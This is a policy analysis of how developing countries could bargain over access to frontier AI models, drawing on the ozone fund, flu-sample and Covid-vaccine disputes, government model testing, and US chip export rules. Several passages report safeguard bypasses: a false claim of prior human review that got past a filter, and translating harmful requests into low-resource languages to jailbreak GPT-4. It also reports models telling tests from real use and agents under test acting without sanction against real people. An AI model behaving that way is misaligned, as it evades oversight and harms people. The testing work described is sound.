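AI has much wider civilian uses than nuclear technology. Only about thirty countries generate nuclear power, and the rest can get electricity from sources such as gas or solar panels. A restriction on a general-purpose AI model would affect offices, schools and hospitals almost everywhere. More people would have reason to resent it than ever cared about enrichment plants, and their governments would value a promise of access more. The strict restrictions of 2026 mostly covered models with unusual hacking ability, and they lasted months rather than decades, so their effects were more limited.

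Software is also much easier to copy than nuclear technology. A country that wants to enrich uranium needs special metals, precise machinery and years of practice, and exporters can watch for purchases of the materials and equipment. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in hours, although running a large model still takes expensive chips. A developer that provides a model over the internet keeps some of the leverage of a uranium supplier, but anyone who steals the weights can ignore its conditions. A leak would also leave little time for diplomacy, since the model could reach every country before diplomats arranged a meeting, whereas nuclear suppliers could negotiate for years about a single reactor.

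Private companies own the leading American AI models, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and many still control nuclear materials directly. In Brazil, nuclear activity is a state monopoly. A government can promise to share a reactor that it owns or licenses, but an American president who promised Brazil access to Mythos would need Anthropic to provide it and someone to pay for it. A company can also refuse or delay access even if no government has decided to exclude a country, and the excluded government may then blame Washington for the company's decision.

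There is no agreed line between safe and dangerous uses of AI. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a country's records. Disputes remain because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors have something to measure. An AI model that can find flaws in a bank's software is as useful to thieves as to the bank's defenders, and its developer may be unable to tell which of them is using it.

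## How access was bargained over in ozone and pandemic agreements

Many developing countries signed the nuclear treaty despite its unequal terms. In negotiations over the ozone layer and pandemics, some of them withheld cooperation until richer countries offered money, technology or medicines. They could do this because they had something the richer countries needed.

### India, China and the ozone fund

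The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap and useful in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of the CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). India therefore argued that rich countries should solve the problem they had caused.

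The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. During this grace period they could increase their use up to that level. The text also promised help with money and technology but did not specify how much or who would provide it, and India and China stayed out.

China and India had bargaining power because of the CFCs they might produce in the future. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. At 0.3 kilograms per person, China's 1.1 billion people could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of annual world production in the early 1970s. Use on that scale could have kept destroying the ozone layer even if rich countries had given up CFCs entirely.

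China demanded that industrial countries pay for a fund. India also wanted the technology to make substitutes, because it feared depending on chemicals that only foreign companies could produce.

Members met in London in June 1990 and agreed to most of this. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records a fund of $160 million for the first three years, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The United States' share was $13.3 million a year, or about five cents per person. Seven developing and seven developed countries would run the fund, and any vote would need a majority in each group.

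The promise on technology was weaker because members only had to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on fair terms. One developing country complained that rich governments passed laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology. Private companies owned much of the safe technology, as they own the leading American AI models.

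India's delegate said that the original protocol had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. But Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1990) shows that in August, when a member of parliament asked whether the fund had committed $40 million each to India and China, the environment minister replied that the fund had earmarked nothing for any country and that India had still not decided whether to join the protocol. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later, almost five years after the original agreement.

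### Whether money or trade penalties brought them in

The protocol also banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with non-members. Without this ban, a refrigerator factory could have moved to a non-member country and exported its products back to members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers the ban the main reason countries joined and complied. The threat to cut off trade was believable because doing so would have protected members' own industries, and members never had to carry it out.

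DeSombre (2000) gives more credit to the fund in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. The 1987 text included both the grace period and the trade ban, yet neither persuaded India or China to join. The ban put pressure on countries that imported CFCs, because joining guaranteed their supply. India and China made their own and could have traded with each other and with other non-members.

The timing suggests that DeSombre is right about what was missing in 1987, but it doesn't show that money alone would have been enough. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision to both the promised payments and its shrinking export market. The protocol had 60 members at the time of the London meeting. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 71 a year later, including 13 new members from the developing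 world. India's factories lost a customer each time a country joined, so the fund probably also made the trade ban more effective.

An AI agreement that denied frontier models to non-members would have a similar weakness if non-members could get good models from China. A ban on importing AI from non-members would also be hard to enforce, because a customer can't easily tell from a model's answers where its developer trained it. Ozone negotiators dropped a similar planned ban, on goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, because experts found it impracticable.

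Paying countries to stop making something can also encourage them to make more of it first. During the grace period, China asked for money to convert one factory making halons, which also destroy ozone, while it was building others. By 1999 it made 90% of the world's halons, and DeSombre feared that developing countries would use their growing production to demand more money. The fund's managers eventually refused to pay for factories built after August 1995. An AI agreement that paid countries to limit their data centres would need a similar cut-off date.

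*Who will win the ozone game?* also criticises the grace period for making the agreement unstable. It argues that developing countries were in a strong enough position to demand larger payments. They later received much more. The Multilateral Fund tripled its budget to $510 million for 1994 to 1996, and its *Pioneering environmental change* puts its grants so far at $4.5 billion across 144 countries. The first $160 million was less than 4% of that total, so the promise to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance was probably worth more than the opening sum.

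The ozone dispute was unusually easy to settle with money. The companies that made CFCs were often the best placed to sell the substitutes, so the agreement gave them new customers. AI developers also want customers, but sharing a model that can break into computers creates a security risk that sharing a new refrigerant did not.

### Indonesia's flu samples

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's (WHO) laboratory network. H5N1 rarely infected people but killed more than half of those known to have caught it, and Indonesia soon had more deaths than any other country. Scientists needed new samples to check whether the virus was becoming more transmissible between people and to keep trial vaccines up to date.

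Countries gave their samples to the network for free, and the network passed suitable strains to vaccine companies. Indonesia objected after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking permission. In a pandemic, rich countries with advance contracts would get such vaccines first, and Indonesia might be unable to buy any. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that the virus belonged to Indonesia under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises countries' rights over their genetic resources.

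Supari's motives went beyond vaccines. She suggested that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons, and standing up to Washington was popular at home. But her complaint about access was reasonable, and other developing countries supported it. Withholding the samples could also have hurt Indonesians, because a vaccine based on old or foreign strains might have protected them less well.

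Indonesia sent a few samples in 2007, but the dispute continued for more than four years. In 2009 a different flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. The WHO delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed. This made it harder to argue that the old system would treat poorer countries fairly in an emergency.

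In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that want the samples must sign contracts with the WHO. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its vaccine as it is produced, reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the WHO's flu laboratory network also pay half of its running costs, together contributing about $28 million a year.

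The contracts set these terms before anyone knows which virus will cause the next pandemic or which countries will be short of vaccine. However, the framework covers only influenza, so it did not help countries that needed Covid-19 vaccines. It also gives less leverage over companies than it once did, because a laboratory can now rebuild a virus from a published genetic sequence without receiving a sample.

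### Covid-19 vaccines and the Pandemic Agreement

By early April 2021, the world had administered more than 700 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that over 87% had gone to high-income and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2% to low-income ones. That was about 1.4 million doses for some 700 million people. By the end of the year, about three in four people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

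COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines and share them out, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. Rich countries had ordered early and bought more than they needed, while COVAX was still raising money. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India largely stopped exporting vaccines in spring 2021 to deal with its own epidemic. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost two billion doses, many of them long after people most wanted them.

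The excluded countries had little to bargain with while vaccines were scarce. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so companies did not need samples from Africa to start developing vaccines. When South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that this punished the country for being good at finding new variants.

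Developing countries gained leverage when governments began negotiating an agreement for the next pandemic, because rich countries wanted faster sharing of dangerous viruses and their sequences. In return, developing countries wanted a guaranteed share of the resulting products. The WHO's members adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It calls for participating manufacturers to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

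No country voted against the pandemic agreement, and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland and Russia. The vaccine shortages of 2021 made governments demand better terms but, as the vote shows, did not turn developing countries against an agreement. Indonesia's dispute shows that similar demands existed long before Covid-19.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is still not in force because governments have not agreed on how sharing would work. They left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is adopted. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that governments missed the May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year.

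The main dispute is over when companies would have to make binding promises. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would apply as soon as anyone received a pathogen. The EU and other industrialised countries objected that obligations at the earliest stage of research could slow scientists, burden small companies and lead some to avoid the system.

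In July the African countries and the EU each proposed a full system. Both systems would use a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample. Under the African proposal, countries that supply pathogens would keep control of the samples and raw data. The EU would keep existing laboratories and databases and add common rules.

Neither proposal has won agreement. As talks resumed in September, almost every regional group that spoke wanted contracts with manufacturers, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). A few days earlier, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, 2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully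 with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a calmer account of that round, in which delegates reached no consensus but moved closer on several points. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests.

After another round of talks in November, governments again promised to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Five years after governments decided to negotiate an agreement, they have still not settled its central exchange. The United States, home to several of the most important vaccine companies, left the talks in January 2025, so even a finished annex may not bind those companies.

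### Where leverage is most reliable

Developing countries may be wrong to rely on control over pathogens as leverage in these talks. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that countries can't reliably control access to a pathogen. Companies can often get the same virus or its sequence elsewhere, and it may be impossible to prove which sample led to a product. Restrictions could also slow scientists trying to develop a vaccine.

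Love suggests that governments instead impose obligations when a company seeks approval to sell its product. This avoids the need to trace the sample, but it shifts power to countries with large markets. A vaccine company could choose not to sell in Malawi, but it could hardly give up sales in the EU. Poorer countries would therefore need richer ones to enforce the obligations on their behalf.

The same reasoning applies to AI. The table shows what developing countries could offer or withhold in negotiations over access to frontier models.

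| Source of leverage | Who has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Developing countries together have a majority at the UN | General Assembly resolutions don't bind companies, which can release models without a vote |
| Minerals | A few countries, such as Congo with cobalt and Chile with copper | Most of these minerals go to other industries, and exporters lose income by withholding them |
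| Data | Countries whose languages have little digital text | Withholding text makes models worse mainly for speakers of those languages |
| Markets | Large countries, such as India, Indonesia and Brazil | Many users pay nothing, and blocking a service hurts them too |
| Sites for data centres | Countries with spare electricity, land and good connections | Developers can usually build elsewhere |
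| Local testing | Countries with testers who know local languages and scams | Developers can ignore the results unless customers or regulators care about them |

Some countries already link minerals to AI in their diplomacy, but none of these sources of leverage gives them the kind of power that India and China had over ozone. Developing countries can't undo an AI safety agreement just by using more AI, as India and China could have undone the ozone agreement by using more CFCs. Only the few countries with enough electricity and chips to host the training of dangerous models have comparable power.

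Access to their markets is probably the most useful leverage large countries have. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. Service returned about four weeks later, after the company had changed its privacy information and controls. India could similarly require developers to give its cyber agency access to restricted models as a condition of government contracts. Barbados would have to act with its neighbours, and even their combined market might be too small to change a developer's plans.

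A country hosting a data centre has more bargaining power after construction than before. A developer choosing a site can compare offers from several governments, but it can't easily move a finished building full of chips. The host could then threaten to raise taxes or restrict electricity. Developers know this, so they may avoid countries that seem likely to do it, or demand guarantees before they build.

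For AI, records of attacks may be the closest equivalent to a new flu sample. If criminals used an AI agent to break into a Kenyan payment company, the company's logs could help banks elsewhere stop the same attack. Kenya could offer to share such records quickly in return for access to defensive tools. But attackers would probably leave similar evidence in other countries, and withholding the records could expose Kenya's own banks to further attacks. Kenya would therefore gain more by agreeing to an exchange in advance than by refusing to share records during an emergency.

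Developing countries may also find it harder to stay united over AI. In the pandemic talks, China belongs to the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mainly developing countries that also includes India, Brazil and South Africa. But China is a leading supplier of AI and could gain customers if American models remained restricted. India also has less reason to press for other countries' access now that some of its own organisations can use Mythos.

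The slow pace of negotiation is another difficulty. Negotiators took almost three years to agree on the ozone fund and more than four to settle the flu dispute, while the strictest limits on access to AI models in 2026 lasted months. Open-weight models would probably match a restricted model long before negotiators agreed on who could use it, so bargaining over access to future models makes more sense.

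Under a bargain like the flu framework, developers could reserve a tenth of the early places on each restricted model for qualified organisations in developing countries. That would have been about five of the 50 organisations in the first release of Mythos Preview, and about 20 of 200 with the June expansion. Each organisation would still have to pass a security check.

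## Who gets to test models and set evaluation standards

Giving banks and cybersecurity teams early access to frontier models would help a country defend itself, but it wouldn't let the government check a developer's safety claims. That requires a different kind of access, which few governments have.

### What a tester needs

Government testers need access to a model before its release, when the developer can still fix problems. They often also need a version without safeguards, because if a safeguarded model refuses to plan an attack, they can't tell whether the model is unable to plan one or has only been trained to refuse.

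Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the company's safeguards. Anthropic gave them unfinished safeguards, versions of models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, internal documents about known weaknesses, and scores from the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get that request past a filter. They also found a more general way around the safeguards, which led Anthropic to redesign them.

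Testers may soon need to look inside models as well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it was. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes levels of access that range from only sending questions and reading the answers to examining the weights, the training data and the developer's records.

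Testing also costs money. Suppose a tester gives a model ten attempts at a long hacking exercise, and each attempt uses 100 million tokens, nearly all of them input. At the launch price of Mythos Preview, the exercise would cost about $25,000 unless the developer waived the charge. A small country could afford one such exercise, but a hundred would cost $2.5 million.

Skilled staff are scarce even in rich countries. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff but has struggled to hire, partly because rigid pay scales put off people from private companies, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's institute can pay above normal government rates.

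The testing site also has to be secure. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and that testers had turned off some safety filters. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. A new institute without such a team might have noticed later or not at all.

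### Which governments can test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is the main forum for government testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members had just completed their first guidance for outside evaluators when they met in Seoul in July 2026. It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best.

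Members agree on methods through the network, but each arranges access to models separately with developers. Anthropic has promised to share findings with Australia's institute and take part in joint evaluations, an arrangement it compares to those it has with the United States, Britain and Japan. The table shows what is known about some members.

| Member | Arrangement | Restricted models in 2026 |
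|---|---|---|
| United States | Testing agreement with Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 before release |
| United Kingdom | Testing agreement with Anthropic | Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 by July; not given Mythos 5.1 before release |
| European Union | Separate offers from OpenAI and Anthropic | Mythos 5 after 13 weeks |
| Japan | Early access and technical information from Anthropic | No known date |
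| Australia | Joint evaluations with Anthropic | No known date |
| Kenya | General cooperation declaration with Anthropic | No known access |

Even Britain's access to models before launch is insecure. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes the first known case of a developer withholding a major model from the British institute before launch. Anthropic gave the model to comparable American organisations and did not publicly explain why it treated the British institute differently. British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism. The British institute's skill is unlikely to be the reason, since Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, considers it more capable overall than its American counterpart.

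The exclusion does not seem to have become policy. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, and the institute also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, according to its December report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. But both companies cooperated voluntarily. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. That might work for Britain or the EU, but probably not for a country with a small market.

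Kenya was the only African country at the network's launch, as Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports. Philip Thigo, its special envoy for technology, represented the country. Membership gives Kenya a say in testing methods, but Kenya has much less capacity than Britain to use them. The International Science Council (2026) reports that most funding for Kenyan AI research comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, and that Kenya has no dedicated AI law.

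Kenya responded to these limits by seeking partners. *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (Lusige, 2026) reports that Thigo met Anthropic's leaders in Silicon Valley in July 2026. In September, Kenya and Anthropic signed a declaration on responsible AI, research and applications, according to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026). A set date for receiving a model is more useful to testers than a general promise to cooperate.

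### What testers outside the gate can't check

A government that can't run a model has to accept someone else's test results. The British institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If an agreement restricted only models that succeed more than half the time, ten attempts would be too few to establish that Mythos Preview fell below the threshold, because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

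Anyone can do this calculation from the published result, so a government without access can still point out that the evidence is weak. But it can't run another ninety attempts to settle the question, or test whether the model would do better with more time or better tools, which could matter more than the sample size.

Excluded countries could add most to existing tests by testing models in their own languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little digital text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried several of these languages could get a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail. But the method needed only a free translation service, so a criminal who speaks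 only English could also exploit a weakness in Zulu. Rich countries would therefore benefit from Zulu-speaking testers too.

The network has begun to study this problem. In 2025 Singapore's institute led Kenya and most other members in a joint test of two open-weight models, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers both varied with the language and the type of harm, so testing in Swahili still requires people who speak it.

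Kenya could take part in this exercise without special access because the models were open-weight. Some tests of closed models don't require special access either. A Kenyan team can use Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, to check whether Fable's safeguards work in Swahili. But the team might have its account blocked if it tried to break the safeguards without permission, and it couldn't measure what the model would do without them. Restricted access therefore limits tests of dangerous abilities more than tests of everyday safety in local languages.

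Money and equipment are often bigger obstacles to everyday safety tests. An early 2025 Brookings essay cites a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi. Only 1% had specialised AI chips on site and 4% paid to use them in the cloud, while the other 95% relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools. The essay also cites an African safety researcher who said developers were sceptical when he asked for access to models. The essay was written more than a year before Mythos, so the access restrictions of 2026 added to an existing problem.

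### The Paris declaration

In Paris on 9 November 2026, governments and companies agreed a declaration on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

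Signatories promise to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, methods and results. Under the text, the network will help make methods and results easier for countries in different regions to use and compare.

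Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way of shutting down models under their control. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic can therefore keep choosing who tests Mythos, and signing gives Sierra Leone no right to test it.

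The signatories support rapid alert systems and want to classify incidents the same way. They see value in sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and other warning signs. But they promise only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, with no deadline. Warnings could be the most useful part of the text for a country with no testers, since a bank can act on an alert without running the model. It leaves unclear whether countries that haven't signed would receive the warnings.

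*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration also has no common limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

### Whether exclusion has weakened support

If exclusion made governments oppose common testing, those without access should have been less willing to sign in Paris. Of the fifteen countries on the June list of places with Mythos users, five signed: Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands. Of the roughly 180 other countries, not counting the United States, only four signed: Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone.

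This is weak support for the claim. Most of the fifteen are rich countries with close ties to France, and those ties could explain both the access and the signatures. Only about 50 people attended the meeting, so most governments may not have had a chance to sign. Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, signed, but Australia, which has a testing agreement with Anthropic, did not. The United States and China, the two governments with the most influence over frontier models, also did not sign, and a lack of access to AI cannot explain why.

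The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) originally listed six governments and remained open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Signing required little of them, so it shows that they did not object to common testing, but not that they would pay for it or accept inspections.

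Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI safety institute, said that US restrictions on Mythos had unsettled national institutes (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Delegates in Seoul asked for earlier access to the US government's information before it took similar action again. They kept working on common methods and finished their guidance that month.

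Yasmine Abdillahi makes a similar demand for Africa in a piece for the Atlantic Council, noting that African governments learned of the June order from the news. Abdillahi wants them to negotiate over access as a bloc, through the African Union or regional bodies, because countries that bargain alone accept poor terms. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had also tied safety to access before the restrictions on access began. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, Vaishnaw called model evaluations and danger thresholds practical approaches, but added that fair access to computing power and data was essential.

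*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2025 report from the China-based World Internet Conference, states the opposite view most clearly. It argues that a zero-sum approach, including technology blockades, weakens countries' ability and willingness to take part in AI safety. The passage names no country that has withdrawn. Most of the report's writing group worked at Chinese institutions, and China has an interest in ending American controls. The report still calls for a common safety framework centred on the United Nations.

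Tanner and colleagues see the summits of summer 2026 as evidence that China wants to build an alternative to the Western institutions. If China's new AI cooperation organisation produced its own tests, a developer could choose whichever standard was easier to pass. But a country that joins the organisation doesn't necessarily oppose the existing network, since Kazakhstan has joined both it and Pax Silica.

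So far, governments and testers without secure access have mostly asked for more information, partners and equipment. Outright refusals to support testing are hard to find. But most developing countries have taken no public position on frontier testing, and their silence could mean indifference, a lack of staff or resentment.

### Ways to widen testing

Several governments could share a regional testing centre. Ten countries that can each afford two testers could together employ twenty, who could cover many more languages. Brookings recommends that African researchers pool their computing power and specialise in tests that developers neglect, such as those in African languages, because a rare skill would give developers a reason to offer them access.

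The main security objection to a regional centre is that each new site gives spies and thieves another target. This objection is strongest if the centre holds a copy of the weights, since a single theft would permanently end the developer's control of the model. The developer could instead keep the model on its own computers, but even a model hosted in Nairobi could be subject to a US order. Abdillahi points out that US export controls generally apply to the company and its technology, wherever the server is. A regional centre would make testing cheaper, but it would not guarantee access to models.

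Supervised remote access would be quicker to arrange. A tester in Accra could log in for two weeks, run an agreed set of tests and then lose access. Hurel and colleagues identify several dangers in outside testing, including stolen passwords, accounts that stay open after the work ends, and the use of a model's answers to reconstruct its abilities. They recommend setting time limits and giving each evaluator only the access needed for the job. Their study, which Google supported, covers private and academic evaluators, not governments. If the tester works for a government, that government's intelligence service might also want to use the account. Testers also worry that the developer, who can see their questions, could train the next model to pass the tests.

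Sharing results carries the least risk of theft, but detailed reports can help attackers. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute proposes that evaluators explain their aims and methods openly while withholding sensitive test questions and successful attacks. Withholding them would protect the most dangerous material but also hide some of what an excluded government needs to check a result.

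Governments with access could reduce this problem by running tests for those without it. For example, Kenyan testers could write 500 questions in Swahili, and the British institute could run them on a restricted model and send back the answers. If some answers were too dangerous to send, two or three Kenyan testers could read them at the institute in London. This would require little extra computing and no new accounts. But it would depend on Britain getting the model in time, which did not happen with Mythos 5.1.

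Countries can also practise testing on open-weight models without a developer's permission. A team that had already tested an open model in Swahili could start work on a restricted one as soon as it got access. But it could not assume the two models would fail in the same way, because each developer trains its own safeguards.

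## Chip export controls and support for compute governance

Even practising on open-weight models requires chips, and the United States has some control over who can buy the best ones. In November 2026 it tightened its export rules for five countries whose help it also needs to keep chips out of China. These countries' responses are the most direct evidence so far of how restricted access affects support for compute governance.

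### Why third countries matter

In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the United States had about 75% of the measured performance of AI computing clusters and China had about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total cluster performance. Clusters were counted by location, so one in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would count as Malaysian.

An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power. But it would need other countries' help to prevent evasion, because companies can ship chips through those countries or rent computing power inside them.

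The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, involves both routes. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the company sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Singapore has investigated whether servers shipped through its ports to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere, contrary to the shipping declarations.

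US export controls already banned smuggling chips to China but generally allowed renting them to Chinese companies. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US officials decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet did not count as an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia chips could therefore train a model on rented ones in Malaysia.

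Malaysia could become a large host of AI chips. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts the maximum electricity demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough to power more than 15 million chips. The real number will be far smaller, because many of these projects are unfinished and many data centres do other work.

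### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule changed the controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some closed models.

The US AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Everyone else, including Switzerland and Senegal, was in the middle tier, where each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards this cap, and companies that met strict security standards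 could exceed it. A government could also double its country's cap by signing a security arrangement with the United States.

The US AI diffusion rule was close to the nuclear bargain of access in return for safeguards. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes one aim as supplying places that were willing to accept safety and security measures. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so nobody found out how many governments would accept these terms.

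Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the withdrawal came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle tier, and the European Commission had objected on the day the US announced the rule. The episode shows that rich countries also resent unequal access to chips. It provides little evidence about poorer countries, most of which would not have come near a cap of 50,000 chips by 2027.

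### The terms of the November 2026 rule

The replacement came on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two main controls.

The first requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the chips might reach unauthorised users. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The licence requirement lets Washington refuse or delay a sale, but it does not ban sales outright. The rule also restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries.

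The second control covers data centres anywhere in the world. It requires a licence for advanced chips that will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or countries under US arms embargoes. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so:

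12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This limit still allows some serious model training. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on similar hardware, which would take about five months on 750 chips. A company could also try to rent 750 chips from each of several data centres, but Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds together centres that work as a single system. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

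| Term | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | About 50,000 chips per middle-tier country | No fixed cap, but sales to five countries need a licence |
| Easier terms for | 18 allies and companies with strong security | Companies with US headquarters or a US parent |
| What a government could gain by cooperating | A doubled cap | No stated benefit |
| What it risks by tolerating evasion | Tighter controls | Import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls |
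| Status | Never enforced | In force since 19 November |

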